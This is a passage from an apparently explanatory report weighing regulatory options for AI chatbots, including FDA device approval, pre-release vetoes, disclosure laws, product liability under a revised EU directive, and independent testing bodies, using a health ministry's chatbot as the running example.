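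This kind of enforcement needs no agreed definition of safety, because the company sets the limit when it makes the claim. It can also discourage companies from making measurable claims, because a regulator can check "fewer than 1 error in 1,000" much more easily than "trusted answers". The ministry can avoid this problem by refusing to buy from a supplier that won't put a number in the contract.

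### Approving a medical use

Medical-device regulators approve a product for a stated purpose. In the United States, software generally becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then looks for a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective for that use. Because the FDA weighs likely benefits against risks, a device doesn't have to be harmless, and heart implants, for example, carry warnings about known risks.

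For most devices, the maker takes an easier route and shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That is hard for a chatbot that can discuss any symptom, because there may be no suitable product to compare it with. In November 2024, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts how to evaluate generative devices, including after they reach the market.

The FDA has also partly addressed the problem of updates by letting a maker submit a plan that states which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it must get. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This works better for a new leaflet database than for a new model from an outside supplier, because nobody can list the model's effects in advance.

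The case for regulating uses instead of models is strongest here. The ministry can describe its users, collect their questions and ask clinicians what harm a bad answer would do, but nobody could do that for every possible use of a general model. If a chatbot answers only questions about taking two listed medicines together, a regulator could approve it based on a few thousand checked answers and a trial with real patients.

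The drawback of approving uses is that people don't keep to them. A company can usually keep its general chatbot outside the device rules by saying it is not intended for diagnosis, but people will still describe their headaches to it. If approval delays the ministry's chatbot or makes it decline most questions, some of its users will go to a general chatbot that no health regulator has examined. Approving uses also does little to stop someone who deliberately looks for the underlying model's dangerous abilities.

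### No release without proof

The strictest position is that developers should not release a general model until they have proved it safe. Its supporters can point out that patients don't have to prove a new drug dangerous before a regulator keeps it off the market. The company that profits from a product is in the best position to study it, and the people it might injure never agreed to the risk. They would say the company should wait until some method can show that its model is safe.

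Applied literally, this requirement would ban general chatbots, since neither sampling nor formal proof can currently meet it. A ban would also harm people: in NOHARM, recommending nothing to a patient risked severe harm more often than following the advice of any AI system tested. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because regulators approve drugs with known, sometimes fatal, side effects when the benefits are large enough.

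Dario Amodei has proposed a rule that regulators could carry out. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compares powerful models to aircraft and argues that government should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells such models, so the rule would bind it as well as its rivals, and smaller companies might struggle to afford the tests.

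A veto like this can work even with imperfect tests. If a regulator applied the imaginary test from the discussion of GPT-6.1 Astra to 100 models, 20 of them unsafe, it would block ten unsafe models and four safe ones. Blocking the four safe models is probably justified if the danger is a biological weapon. But the other ten unsafe models would go on sale, perhaps with a government approval that makes people trust them more. A law that creates a veto should therefore forbid companies from advertising a pass as proof of safety.

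### Disclosure, or payment after harm

Supporters of disclosure and audit can reply that their approach is already working. It doesn't require regulators to know which tests are good, and it produces records that might lead to better tests. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. However, a developer can be completely open about a dangerous model and still release it. Publishing a risk also helps only if someone who reads about it can act, and most chatbot users will never read a 200-page risk report.

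A court deciding liability examines one injury, so it doesn't have to estimate the model's failure rate, and nobody has to decide in advance whether the limit on that rate should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. The developer pays for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to look for failures that no regulator has thought of.

The EU is about to make such claims easier. A revised directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove a defect, a court can presume one where it seems likely. Courts will still have to decide when a chatbot's wrong answer counts as a defect.

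Many injured people never sue. They may not realise that the advice was wrong, or may have no record of the conversation. Suppose an average injury costs 500,000 euros and one injured person in ten wins full compensation. The developer expects to pay 50,000 euros per injury, so it has no financial reason to spend 100,000 preventing one, even though that would save society a net 400,000. Compensation also comes too late for someone who has died, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer could leave most victims unpaid. The American disclosure laws don't solve these problems, since New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under them.

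### Who should run the tests

Both a veto and a serious audit need a competent tester that is independent of the company being tested. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body in July 2026. Such a body could keep its questions secret, use the same scoring rules for every developer and build up experience that a ministry buying one chatbot could not.

The cost of model access is a good argument for a testing body with its own funding. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to a model, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an OpenAI security incident. The model came from the same family as one involved in the incident. A testing body could pay for its own access with a levy on all large developers, much as Illinois can charge them for the cost of running its law.

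Who controls the body matters as much as who pays for it. If industry runs it, it can probably hire better engineers and get access sooner, but companies would be writing the tests for their own products. A government body would be more independent, but unless a law made access compulsory, it couldn't test a model that a developer declined to hand over. AISI may face this problem with some newer models. Either kind of body could make the same mistake about every model, which is a reason to let other researchers test the models too.

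None of this would give the body a test for Certificate A. It would be most useful for finding the few abilities dangerous enough to justify stopping a release, because later controls may not help with those. The ministry can switch off a chatbot that gives bad advice about ibuprofen, warn its users and compensate the people it hurt. But if a developer publishes a model that can guide someone through making a virus, a regulator's order won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.
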